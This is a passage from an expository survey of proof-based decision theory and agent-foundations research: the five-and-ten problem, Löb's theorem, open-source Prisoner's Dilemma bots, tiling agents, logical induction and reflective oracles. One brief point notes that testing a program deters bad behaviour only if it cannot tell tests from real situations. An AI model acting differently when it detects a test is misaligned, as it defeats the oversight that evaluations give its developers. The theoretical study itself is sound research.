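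The model also lets us prove what an agent does. Informal decision theory often ends in a clash of intuitions. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz criticises a theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that is closely related to UDT. In one of his cases, a person can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer who is very good at predicting who will pay. The theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, but he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

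In an open-source game, researchers can prove which action a program takes and what payoff it gets. They can therefore resolve disagreements about what a program does, as they did with DIMCID, whose published result against CooperateBot was wrong. Proofs cannot settle which action is rational, though. The five-and-ten problem is useful partly because nobody disputes that the ten is better.

### Graphs and proofs

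A third advantage is that nobody has to mark the boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. Soares and Fallenstein compare proof search with graphs to show how much work this saves.

In a causal graph of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's action is a separate node, and the agent changes only its own. Suppose the agent thinks the other player cooperates with probability p. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 and defecting is worth 3p, so defecting is better by one point whatever p is. The calculation uses the same p for both actions, even when the other player is an exact copy that can't act differently from the agent.

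An obvious repair is to add a node for the algorithm that both players run, with arrows to both actions. When the agent changes this node, both actions change. Soares and Fallenstein describe two obstacles to this "logical graph".

The first problem is drawing the graph. Someone has to recognise an algorithm in the physical processes that carry it out, even if the other player's version is written in a different programming language or is deliberately obscure. Finding exact copies isn't enough. Suppose an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph should show the opponent's action depending on both the agent's algorithm and a separate source of randomness, but no general method produces that graph from a description of the world.

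The second obstacle is working out how a change to the algorithm's node affects other algorithms. The effect on the 80% opponent is clear because its rule refers to the agent. The effect is much less clear for an algorithm that merely correlates with the agent's, or for another agent that acts on a rough model of the first.

A proof-based agent doesn't need the graph, because the world program already contains the agent. For the 80% opponent, that program can return the weighted average of the payoffs in the two cases. The agent then finds short proofs that cooperating yields 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 and defecting yields 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so it cooperates.

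The designer must still supply the world program and the agent's own code, but doesn't have to specify where the agent is in that program. The method also depends on what PA can prove. If a copy is so well disguised that PA can't prove it matches the agent, the agent can't take the match into account. Soares and Fallenstein add that the required proofs may not exist in random environments, or when other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do.

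Schwarz would not count cooperation with a copy as an advantage, since he holds that a prisoner should confess even if her clone faces the same choice. If he is right, the causal graph gives the correct answer in that case, but someone would still have to draw the graph.

### Models that nobody runs

Modal UDT needs a halting oracle, so nobody could build it. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical algorithm. They argue that without such a definition, it is hard to justify much confidence that a practical rule will make good decisions.

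Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point with an imaginary argument between a computer science theorist and a programmer. The programmer complains that nobody would ever run the theorist's abstract model, because it would take far too much computation. The theorist replies that the model is meant to explain something that also happens in programs people would want to run.

They admit that this defence doesn't cover every model. Sometimes the feature that makes a model impossible to run also makes it too unlike the thing it is meant to explain. AIXI is their example. We can learn from it about agents that approximately update on evidence over a good enough set of hypotheses. But AIXI has to be much bigger than its environment, and embedded agents face problems that are different in kind from the one it solves.

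We can apply the same test to unlimited proof search. Spurious proofs and cooperation between FairBots both still occur when the search is limited, so the idealisation matters little for these results. It may matter more for PrudentBot, since nobody knows whether bounded PrudentBots cooperate with each other.

### Does the trouble come from certainty?

Real agents are never quite sure what they will do. Even an AI that knows its source code perfectly can't know its hardware perfectly. Perhaps the five-and-ten problem arises only because the agent in the model has no such uncertainty.

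Certainty does cause trouble in theories based on probability. Such theories often evaluate an action A by the probability of each outcome B given A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If the agent is certain that it won't take A, both P(A) and P(A and B) are 0, and the formula becomes 0/0. An ideal Bayesian agent can't easily avoid this, because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so if it knows its own deterministic source code, it also knows its own action.

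Schwarz rejects the idea that this makes the expected payoff undefined, and notes that many people, from Kolmogorov to Hájek, have argued against it. A simple example shows why. A point chosen at random on a globe has probability 0 of lying exactly on the equator, but if it does lie there, it is reasonable to think it equally likely to be in the eastern or western hemisphere. Schwarz also sees no reason why an agent should prefer an action with a defined payoff to one with an undefined payoff.

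This answer works for events that are possible but have probability 0. In the proof-based model, however, an action the agent doesn't take is logically impossible given its code. Let A be the statement that the agent takes such an action. If the agent supposes A, it should give A probability 1. But "not A" is a logical truth, so it should also have probability 1, and no probability function allows both. Division by zero gives no answer, whereas a false supposition in the proof-based model implies every answer.

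Adding uncertainty about the world doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent can be 95% sure that it faces the problem and still have the usual trouble within that 95%. If the other 5% pays nothing whatever the agent does, taking the five is worth 4.75 on average and taking the ten is worth 9.50. The agent again looks for a proof that the five is better on average. If it finds a proof of "taking the five leads to 4.75, and taking the ten leads to 0", it takes the five, which makes the first half true and the second half vacuously true. Löb's theorem applies as it did in the original problem.

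An agent that is uncertain about its own action avoids 0/0, but its expectations may still be unreasonable. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent nearly always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. The expected payoff for going right is well defined, but terrible. If the agent always goes left for this reason, it has made a mistake, because deciding to go right wouldn't damage its circuits.

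The discussion under *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* explains the distinction with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did" is plainly true, since Kennedy was killed. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else would have" is much more doubtful. Probabilities given an action are like the first sentence. An agent that learned it had gone right should conclude that a ray had probably hit it, but this doesn't tell it what would happen if it chose to go right.

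### Learning by random exploration

A stronger reply is to make the agent take every action now and then, which is called epsilon-exploration after the small probability ε of trying something different. An agent that faces the five-and-ten problem many times and sometimes takes the ten will see that it gets 10.

The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes an agent take a different action if it is too sure which action it will take. This resembles the chicken rule, except that the agent acts on confidence instead of proof.

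Exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action routinely. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with someone applying to be a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A random theft might go well for the guard, since the interviewer may be unable to foresee it or may see no point in punishing a single lapse, but a guard who stole routinely would seem far less trustworthy.

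The same thing can happen in an open-source Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose an agent plays many rounds against opponents that read its current code and cooperate if they can prove that it cooperates with probability at least 0.9. At first, it cooperates 95% of the time and defects the rest of the time to explore. Its opponents cooperate, so it gets 2 points when it cooperates and 3 when it defects. If it concludes that defection is better and starts to defect 95% of the time, its opponents defect too. It now gets 0 when it defects and −1 when it cooperates, so the new results also favour defection. Its average payoff has fallen from about 2 points a round to about 0, even though every payoff it recorded was accurate.

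Random exploration can therefore solve the five-and-ten problem for an agent that faces it repeatedly and that nobody is trying to predict. This limits how widely the problem applies. Uncertainty alone doesn't solve it, and exploration fails exactly when other agents reason about the agent that is exploring.

### Supposing something possible

Another objection is that the model creates its own difficulty by asking the agent to suppose a logical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly evaluate an act A by supposing that their theory recommends it, even when this is mathematically impossible. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this decision problem" instead. This claim is contingent, because there are possible agents who choose A.

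He has good reasons to avoid impossible suppositions. One is that when mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if the theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, supposing that it recommends two would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square. For a proof-based agent, the same difficulty takes the form of spurious proofs.

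Schwarz also asks whether the theory, if it gave a different answer in one problem, would still give its actual answers in others. If not, it might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem. *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* is equally pessimistic, arguing that nobody has given a good account of logically incoherent worlds and that reasoning about such a world eventually leads to a contradiction.

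*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* finds a related fault in causal decision theory. If we suppose that an agent that actually defects cooperates instead, causal decision theory keeps everything the same up to the moment of choice, so the agent is the kind that defects until it "magically" cooperates. The post calls this kind of supposition inconsistent, and says that claims about what could have been must ultimately rest on consistent models.

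In the proof-based model, though, the agent knows its own code. If that code outputs 5, then PA refutes "I am the kind of agent who takes the ten" just as it refutes "I take the ten". For its supposition to be possible, the agent has to imagine that its code is different. *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* calls this approach policy-dependent source code and notes in its discussion that the approach avoids logical incoherence.

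In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can evaluate taking the ten by imagining any program that takes it, because all of them get 10. The same holds for every fair problem, where the payoff depends only on the action. But the opponents in an open-source game can read the code. Suppose an opponent cooperates only with programs whose code has an even number of symbols. The supposition "I am the kind of agent who defects" then gives a payoff of 3 if the imagined program has an even number of symbols and 0 if it has an odd number, and the supposition doesn't determine which program to imagine.

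Copies cause the same difficulty here as they do for the operator that builds altered versions of an agent, because someone still has to find the copies in the world. Schwarz's proposal shows that the five-and-ten problem by itself doesn't force anyone to reason about the impossible, but we still have to say what else would be different if the agent were different.

### Who decides what would have happened?

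Anyone who reads the code of the five-and-ten problem can see that taking the ten leads to 10. It may therefore seem that the problem's description contains the right counterfactual and the agent fails to use it.

Demski and Garrabrant explain why this looks so easy from outside. We described the universe first and then supplied an agent, so if one agent does badly, we can replace it with another and see what that one gets. Treating agents as replaceable already divides the world into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes. Demski and Garrabrant consider making this division most of the work. But an agent inside the universe can't observe what the universe would return for a different agent.

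There may be no correct counterfactuals, only ones that agents invent. Even so, intelligent agents do something when they make decisions, and we still don't know what it is. People have no trouble taking the ten rather than the five. Someone who is sure he will take the ten may have an absurd idea of what taking the five would mean, such as that he would have to be blind. This does no harm, because he still sees that taking the five would be worse. The formal agent can instead know that it is taking the five, and its absurd prediction about taking the ten then keeps it from seeing its mistake.

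In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves the correct answer, but the agent has no way to tell that theorem from the spurious one. The objection is correct that we can judge an agent from outside, as we do with Fallenstein's optimality theorem for fair problems, but this doesn't give the agent a method for deciding.

The outside view can also fail, because it assumes that we can put any agent into the hole, and some problems don't allow this. Suppose an accurate predictor must announce whether the agent will act, and let p be "the agent acts". If the agent always does the opposite of the announcement, an accurate announcement would require p ↔ ¬p, which has no solution, so the scenario can't exist. If the agent always does what the predictor announces, the equation is p ↔ p. Either announcement would then be accurate, so the predictor can control the agent by choosing between them. Demski and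 Garrabrant add that the agent still has some power, because it chooses how it would respond to each announcement and can choose a pattern that serves it well.

### Reading only part of the program

Barasz and colleagues say the most notable artificial feature of their setup is that players can read each other's source code without error, followed by the extremely long computations that even a bounded version might need. They ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They consider people's ability to read one another only very slightly analogous to their model. They think governments and corporations may be closer to it, but wouldn't consider the application straightforward there either. They claim to show only that a better decision theory is possible, not that it is practical.

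This objection affects cooperation but not the five-and-ten problem, which has no opponent. Even an opponent who predicts imperfectly can make a difference. Soares and Fallenstein show this with an artificial agent whose programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. Suppose they cooperate exactly when they predict that the agent will. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 to the agent, and defecting is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

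Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency, in which a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program that the opponent might be, and a "transparency map" determines which belief each opponent produces. If every program produces a belief that identifies it with certainty, the result is the usual open-source game. If all programs produce the same belief, the players learn nothing and are in effect playing the original game.

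They also find a condition under which partial information is worth no more than none. A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program he might submit and whatever belief it might receive, he can replace it with another program that

- looks the same to the opponent, and
- takes any action he likes when it receives that belief.

If both players have undetectable deviations and neither picks a program at random, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the corresponding Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

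To prove this, suppose two programs are in equilibrium. If a player could do better against the opponent's action, he could switch to a program that takes the better action and looks the same. The opponent's program would receive the same belief and act as before, so the player would gain, contradicting the assumption. Each player's action must therefore be a best reply to the other's, so the actions form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, any Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium if each player submits a program that always takes his equilibrium action.

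This theorem shows that open-source cooperation needs information about what the opponent's program will do in this match. A player can learn a great deal else about the program and still have no reason to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of testing a program only on certain inputs. Its designer can change what it does on all other inputs without anyone noticing, so testing deters bad behaviour only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real situation.

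Cooperation is still possible between the two extremes. Duclaux and colleagues adapt FairBot(k) to consider every program its opponent might be. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total is at least α, a threshold they call its caution. Unlike FairBot(k), the adapted program can be exploited, because its actual opponent may not be one of those it proved would cooperate.

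They ran experiments with adapted versions of their eight programs, using the payoffs given earlier. They measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Some signals reflected how similarly two programs behave, and others reflected how similar their code is. The table shows the lowest transparency they tested at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

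| Caution (α) | Signals about behaviour | Signals about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With α = 0.8 and signals about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where they cycled.

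Cooperation therefore doesn't require perfect access to source code, at least in this small collection of programs. The thresholds assume that the short proofs in the floor cases don't exist. If they do exist, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but no longer through a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether more transparency always helps, since a more informative signal changes what every program receives and so may change what it does. Unlike real agents, both of their players still know the complete list of programs they might meet.

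## Difficulties the model leaves unsolved: self-trust, uncertainty and learning

The players that Duclaux and colleagues model know every program they might meet, even when transparency is only partial. Emmy doesn't start with that knowledge, and she can't finish most of the proofs she would need. She will also have changed by the time she carries out her longer plans. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, treat these as research problems separate from decision theory, which is the proof-based model's main subject. The model can represent the problem of trusting a successor but doesn't solve it, and it assumes away most of what makes uncertainty and learning hard.

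### Trusting a successor

An agent with long-term goals has to rely on later agents, which may be machines it builds or later versions of itself. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between the two, because an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment. In either case, the agent can't work out everything in advance. For example, someone driving to a new city plans the route but not every step, and trusts herself to manage the rest when she gets there. If the successor is more intelligent than the agent, the agent can't predict the successor's actions in detail, because doing so would require being as intelligent as the successor.

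Fallenstein and Soares discuss how an agent can reason reliably about such successors in *Vingean Reflection*. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced their paper, real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs, but proof seemed to be the best formal model of such abstract reasoning then available. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that, in a deterministic logical system, an agent trusts its successors if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true.

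Suppose an agent's goal, G, is that no disaster ever happens. It takes an action only if PA proves that the action leads to G, and otherwise it shuts down, which we assume is safe. The agent considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. It knows from the successor's code that if the successor takes an action b, then □(b → G). To conclude that b really leads to G, it also needs

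□(b → G) → (b → G).

By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it already proves b → G. The agent would therefore have to check every action the successor might take, in every situation it might face, before building it, so the successor would save the agent no work.

We can't solve this by adding axioms to the agent's system which state that whatever that same system proves is true. One of them would be "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", so the system would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. A consistent agent thus can't prove in general that whatever its own proof system proves is true, which is called the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described it in a 2013 draft about "tiling" agents, which approve of successors that follow the same rules, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

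Engineers routinely verify programs, even though no algorithm can verify every program. An engineer who verifies an agent that uses PA can assume that PA is sound, because he isn't limited to what PA proves. The obstacle appears when the verifier uses the same system as the agent it verifies, and that agent acts on whatever it proves.

### Weaker and weaker systems

An agent with a stronger system can trust a successor with a weaker one. For example, PA+1 can show that an agent using PA will not cause a disaster:

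1. Suppose PA proves b → G, but b → G is false.
2. Then the successor takes action b, and a disaster happens after some finite number of steps.
3. PA can reproduce those steps, so it also proves that b → G is false.
4. PA is therefore inconsistent, which contradicts an axiom of PA+1.

The same argument lets PA+2 trust PA+1, and so on. An agent that starts with PA+3 can therefore have three generations of successors.

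| Generation | Agent's proof system | Strongest system in the series it can trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PA+3 | PA+2 |
| 2 | PA+2 | PA+1 |
| 3 | PA+1 | PA |
| 4 | PA | none |

Starting with a larger number only postpones the end. A successor with a weaker system can still be faster than its parent and search longer proofs, but it can't reach some of its parent's conclusions. For instance, a descendant of PrudentBot that had only PA would defect against a copy of itself.

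Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found ways around the obstacle that keep the proof system the same from one generation to the next. In one of them, which they call parametric polymorphism, we add a symbol κ to PA. It stands for a natural number that the system doesn't specify. For every sentence φ, the new system has this axiom:

If κ > 0 and this system proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

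These axioms closely resemble the ones that make a system inconsistent, but induction on κ shows that everything this system proves is true for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect, so everything the system proves is true for κ = 0. If κ is 1, they add only that provable sentences hold for κ = 0, which we have just shown. The same reasoning applies to each larger value. The system proves that it is consistent if κ > 0, but it can't prove κ > 0, so this doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem.

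Suppose an agent acts only if this system proves that its action prevents disaster for the next κ steps. Its successor follows the same rule, starting one step later. From a proof that the successor's action is safe for κ steps, the agent may conclude that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps. If the present step is also safe, the agent's own action is safe for κ steps, which is what it had to prove. (If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.) The agent can therefore build a successor with exactly the same proof system. Since the proofs hold for every κ, no disaster ever happens.

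The method works for preventing disasters because the agent can divide that task into steps. It doesn't work if the successor has to achieve something eventually, such as pressing a button. If the successor proves that it will press the button, the agent can conclude only that the successor will press it if κ > 0, and the system can't prove that κ > 0.

More generous trust leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose each agent in an endless series presses a button unless it can prove that a later agent will press it. The first agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or prove that a later agent will. If the first agent trusts such a proof, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way and leaves the job to its successor. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody presses the button. Demski and Garrabrant write that agents that trust their future selves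 because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust them without a reason tend to be consistent but put things off forever.

The positive results on tiling also cover few kinds of agent. Demski and Garrabrant mention agents that aim only to reach an acceptable threshold, which also avoid the five-and-ten problem. An agent that wants the best available outcome faces both the tiling problem and the five-and-ten problem.

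One way forward may be to give up proof as the standard. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But an agent can reason this way only if it has sensible probabilities for logical and mathematical statements.

### Degrees of belief in unproved statements

The proof-based model can't express logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that are already settled by logic but not yet proved or refuted. A search either finds a proof or doesn't, so FairBot(k) treats an opponent whose cooperation it can almost prove the same way as one that obviously defects. An agent that meets an unfamiliar program may need what Levine calls "graded confidence" before any proof is available.

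Ordinary probability theory isn't much help either. It requires an agent to give probability 1 to every logical truth, including those nobody has had time to prove. Demski and Garrabrant compare probability to a pair of scales on which possible worlds are the weights, and an observation removes some of them. But an agent that hasn't worked out what a hypothesis implies doesn't know whether to count it for or against a given claim.

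If an agent starts with some probabilities for mathematical statements and updates them as new proofs appear, its beliefs can swing wildly instead of settling on reasonable estimates. This can happen because, by an extension of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory, so every computable starting point contains a mistake somewhere.

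Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, replaces consistency with a weaker requirement. It treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true, so a price of $0.70 represents a probability of 70%. Each day, a slow process proves more theorems, and traders buy and sell shares. The traders are polynomial-time algorithms, so their running time doesn't grow too quickly from day to day. The prices satisfy the **logical induction criterion** if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

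To see why this leads to sensible beliefs, suppose the market kept pricing the sentences in some series at $0.30, although a fast algorithm could identify them all as true. A trader could buy a share in each sentence and gain $0.70 every time. The prices must therefore come to reflect the pattern, even if the proofs arrive much later. If no fast algorithm can find a pattern, the prices reflect how often the sentences are true. For instance, if no trader can find a pattern in the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is 7" approaches $0.10.

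An inductor also comes to assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that PA has no short proof of a contradiction, where "short" can include proofs far too long for the inductor to check. In the matches that Duclaux and colleagues call floors, cooperation depends on whether a proof of a similar claim fits within a program's search limit. An agent that acted on high probabilities might not need that proof, but it would lose FairBot's guarantee of never cooperating with a defector, because even a very probable sentence can be false.

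### Self-reference in a market

Each day, a market prices a new sentence, which says that its own price that day is below $0.50. A trader can profit by buying the sentence if its price is clearly below $0.50, since it is then true, or by selling it if its price is clearly above $0.50, since it is then false. The market can avoid unlimited losses only if the prices of these sentences approach $0.50.

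A proof-based agent responds differently to self-referential sentences like this one. The equation p ↔ ¬□p has a definite solution because PA does not prove p, whereas the inductor eventually treats its sentence like the toss of a fair coin.

The market also gives an inductor some trust in its own later beliefs. If a trader could predict that the price of a share would be higher next month, it could buy the share today and sell it then, so today's price has to be close to the expected later one. More precisely, the inductor's present probability for φ, given that a later price of φ will be above $0.90, is roughly 90% or more. PA can't prove even "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every φ. The inductor avoids this Löbian obstacle because its trust is approximate and never amounts to a proof.

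This is trust in beliefs, however, and an agent also has to choose actions. For that it needs to know what would happen if it took an action that it will in fact reject, and here the criterion is silent. Suppose an agent faces a complicated version of the five-and-ten problem and will take the five. On some day, the market has these prices:

- "The agent takes the ten": $0.002
- "The agent takes the ten and gets 10": $0.0002

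The ratio of the prices implies that taking the ten has only a 10% chance of yielding 10. A trader who spots the mistake can bet on getting 10 if the agent takes the ten, but the bet is called off when the agent takes the five. Traders can also make money by selling both kinds of share, since both end up worthless. This pushes the prices towards zero without correcting their ratio. The agent's estimate of what it would get by taking the ten is still badly wrong, even though both prices are within a fraction of a cent of the truth.

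An inductor therefore gives good probabilities for what is true, which here includes the fact that the agent doesn't take the ten, but it doesn't supply counterlogicals. Random exploration would correct the estimate by keeping the first price away from zero, but it has drawbacks when others are predicting the agent.

### Cooperation without certainty

Payor's lemma, which gives a short proof that a group of agents cooperates, survives the move to probabilities better than Löb's theorem does. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* proves a version of this kind. To see why it works, let Sx mean "everyone in the group is at least 90% sure of x", where x is the sentence that they all cooperate. We need two assumptions:

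- If the system proves A → B, it also proves SA → SB. (A consequence is at least as probable as what implies it.)
- If the system proves A, it also proves SA.

Suppose each agent cooperates if it is at least 90% sure of Sx → x, the claim that the group will cooperate if everyone is at least 90% sure that it will. Then S(Sx → x) → x follows from the agents' code. This is the lemma's premise with S in place of □. The lemma's six-line proof still works after this replacement, with the two assumptions about S in place of D1 and D2, so the system proves x.

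The usual proof of Löb's theorem fails here because one step combines two sentences that are only probable. If an agent is 90% sure of A → B and 90% sure of A, it may be only 80% sure of B, which is below the threshold. Payor's proof only moves from a sentence to one that provably follows from it, so the agent's confidence doesn't fall at any step.

The assumptions are still demanding, because the agents must respect every provable implication immediately, which a logical inductor does only in the long run. The agents must also be able to prove S(Sx → x) → x, so they need to know one another's rules. Since x is then a theorem, the agents end up certain that they will all cooperate. The lemma is useful because it shows that agents can cooperate without requiring certainty of each other, but it does not help an agent whose opponent's code is hidden.

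### The missing hypothesis

In the proof-based model, the agent has the exact code of U from the start, so it does not have to learn what the world is like. An agent can hold a complete description of a world that contains it, because the code of U can be short and can call A where the agent belongs. Demski and Garrabrant likewise allow that an agent smaller than its world could know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, while working out only some of what follows from them. It is harder for an agent to find such a description by learning.

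In the standard Bayesian theory of learning, an agent starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability, and shifts its belief towards those that predict its observations well. Most of the theory's strong results assume **realizability**, which means that the true environment is one of the hypotheses. The proof-based model assumes an extreme form of realizability, in which agents consider only one hypothesis and it is always correct.

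Bayesian learning keeps one useful guarantee without realizability: the agent predicts almost as well as the best of its hypotheses, even if all of them are false. If a hypothesis starts with a prior probability of 1/1,000, the agent's total loss (measured by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened) exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however many predictions it makes.

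Other guarantees also fail when none of an agent's hypotheses is true. For example, its beliefs may never settle. Suppose an agent watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 or that it is 2/3, and starts with even odds between them. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them. Once there have been ten more heads than tails, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of 2/3, and once there have been ten more tails than heads, they are 1,024 to 1 in favour of 1/3. Both will happen again and again if the tosses continue, so the agent will keep switching between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other. Demski and Garrabrant add that such an agent's estimates of averages and hidden causes may be arbitrarily bad.

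AIXI doesn't solve the problem. It predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, but the known results about how well it acts also require realizability.

An embedded agent must also work out which part of the world it is. One suggestion that Demski and Garrabrant report is to represent separately what the agent knows by introspection, what the universe might be like, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. In the proof-based model, the agent already has this bridge because it knows its own code and can look for it in U. A physical agent would have to recognise itself in a description of matter, and it isn't clear that this three-part division is the right way to begin.

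### Learning about other learners

Realizability is even harder to achieve when several agents learn about each other. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road's final route while the builders check the map and deliberately build a different route. Any map will be wrong, however much the mapmaker knows. Similarly, a player in matching pennies who knows what her opponent expects can make any definite prediction of her move wrong.

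Game theory avoids the paradox by letting players randomise, but Nash equilibrium assumes that they already know their opponents' strategies. The grain of truth problem is how they could learn these strategies instead. Each agent needs a reasonably limited set of hypotheses and must assign positive probability to the others' actual behaviour. This is difficult because the others are also learning, with hypotheses of their own. If each agent considers only hypotheses simpler than itself, two equally complex agents will exclude each other. If each instead predicts the other by running it, neither computation finishes.

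Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to deal with this. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. When asked whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than q, it answers correctly unless the probability is exactly q, in which case it may answer at random.

The permission to randomise prevents contradictions. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers:

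- If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would answer "yes", and the program would always output 0.
- If the probability were below 1/2, the oracle would answer "no", and the program would always output 1.
- If the probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle can answer "yes" half the time, and then the program does output 1 half the time.

Only the last case is consistent. The same reasoning applies to two players of matching pennies who consult such an oracle and choose their best replies, so each shows heads half the time. Modal agents have no equilibrium in this game because they can't randomise. With reflective oracles, agents are ordinary programs in the environment that other agents reason about. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a very general solution to the grain of truth problem.

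Reflective oracles don't reproduce cooperation between FairBots. An agent that uses the oracle to find out how likely its opponent is to cooperate, and then chooses the best reply, defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the answer is, even against its own copy. We could instead program the agent to cooperate if the oracle reports that its opponent probably will, but the definition of the oracle doesn't determine whether two such agents cooperate. The same problem arises with a single program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the answer. Probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1 are all consistent. The corresponding equation for provability, p ↔ □p, has exactly one solution because of Löb's theorem. Provability therefore settles what happens when two agents each cooperate on the condition that the other does, although reflective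 oracles are better suited to opponents that randomize to avoid being predicted.

The oracle also brings back the unrealistic assumption that agents using it have unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs, so they have no logical uncertainty.

### Choosing before the evidence arrives

A learning agent has to decide how to respond to what it observes. In the basic model, the function A() takes no input, so the agent observes nothing and chooses one action. The model therefore leaves out a difficulty that Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with a card game.

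Alice gets a card that is High or Low with equal probability, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² if it is High, so he does best by stating what he believes. He is in another room and can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

If Alice gets a Low card and shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show Low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is High. The table compares her four possible policies.

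| Alice's policy | Loss with Low | Loss with High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show only Low | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show only High | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Before seeing her card, Alice would want to commit to never showing it. Updateless decision theory recommends the response she would have chosen in advance, so she should hide the card even though she now knows that it is Low and that hiding it will cost her 25 cents.

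We can add this to the proof-based model by letting A take the card as an input and having the world program run A on both cards and return the average result. An agent could then prove what each of the four policies leads to and choose the last. This works because the world program already lists everything that Alice might see. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, a real agent's earlier self can't make all the decisions in advance, because it hasn't thought of all the possibilities.

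Choosing a whole policy at once also takes a huge amount of computation. Demski and colleagues distinguish two versions of the theory. UDT 1.1 chooses the best complete policy, while UDT 1.0 chooses each response only when it is needed, but still evaluates it using the agent's prior. UDT 1.0 is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is told which attempt it is on and expects to press red on the other one, pressing red now is the better choice, and it ends up with $5. Proof-based agents have the same coordination problem when they must meet at either a park or a station.

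### When updateless agents trust themselves

An updateless agent already does what its earlier self would have wanted, so it should have little reason to change its own rules. Demski and colleagues try to turn this idea into theorems about tiling. They say an agent trusts a later agent if it wouldn't prefer to modify that later agent when given the chance.

A short proof shows that UDT 1.1 never gains by rewiring itself if the environment is fair, meaning that a policy's payoff depends only on the agent's outward behavior. For any policy in which a robot rewires itself, there is another with the same payoff in which it only pretends to, then behaves as the rewired robot would have. But the result shows little about trust, as Demski and colleagues admit, because a single calculation decides everything and no part of the agent has to rely on another.

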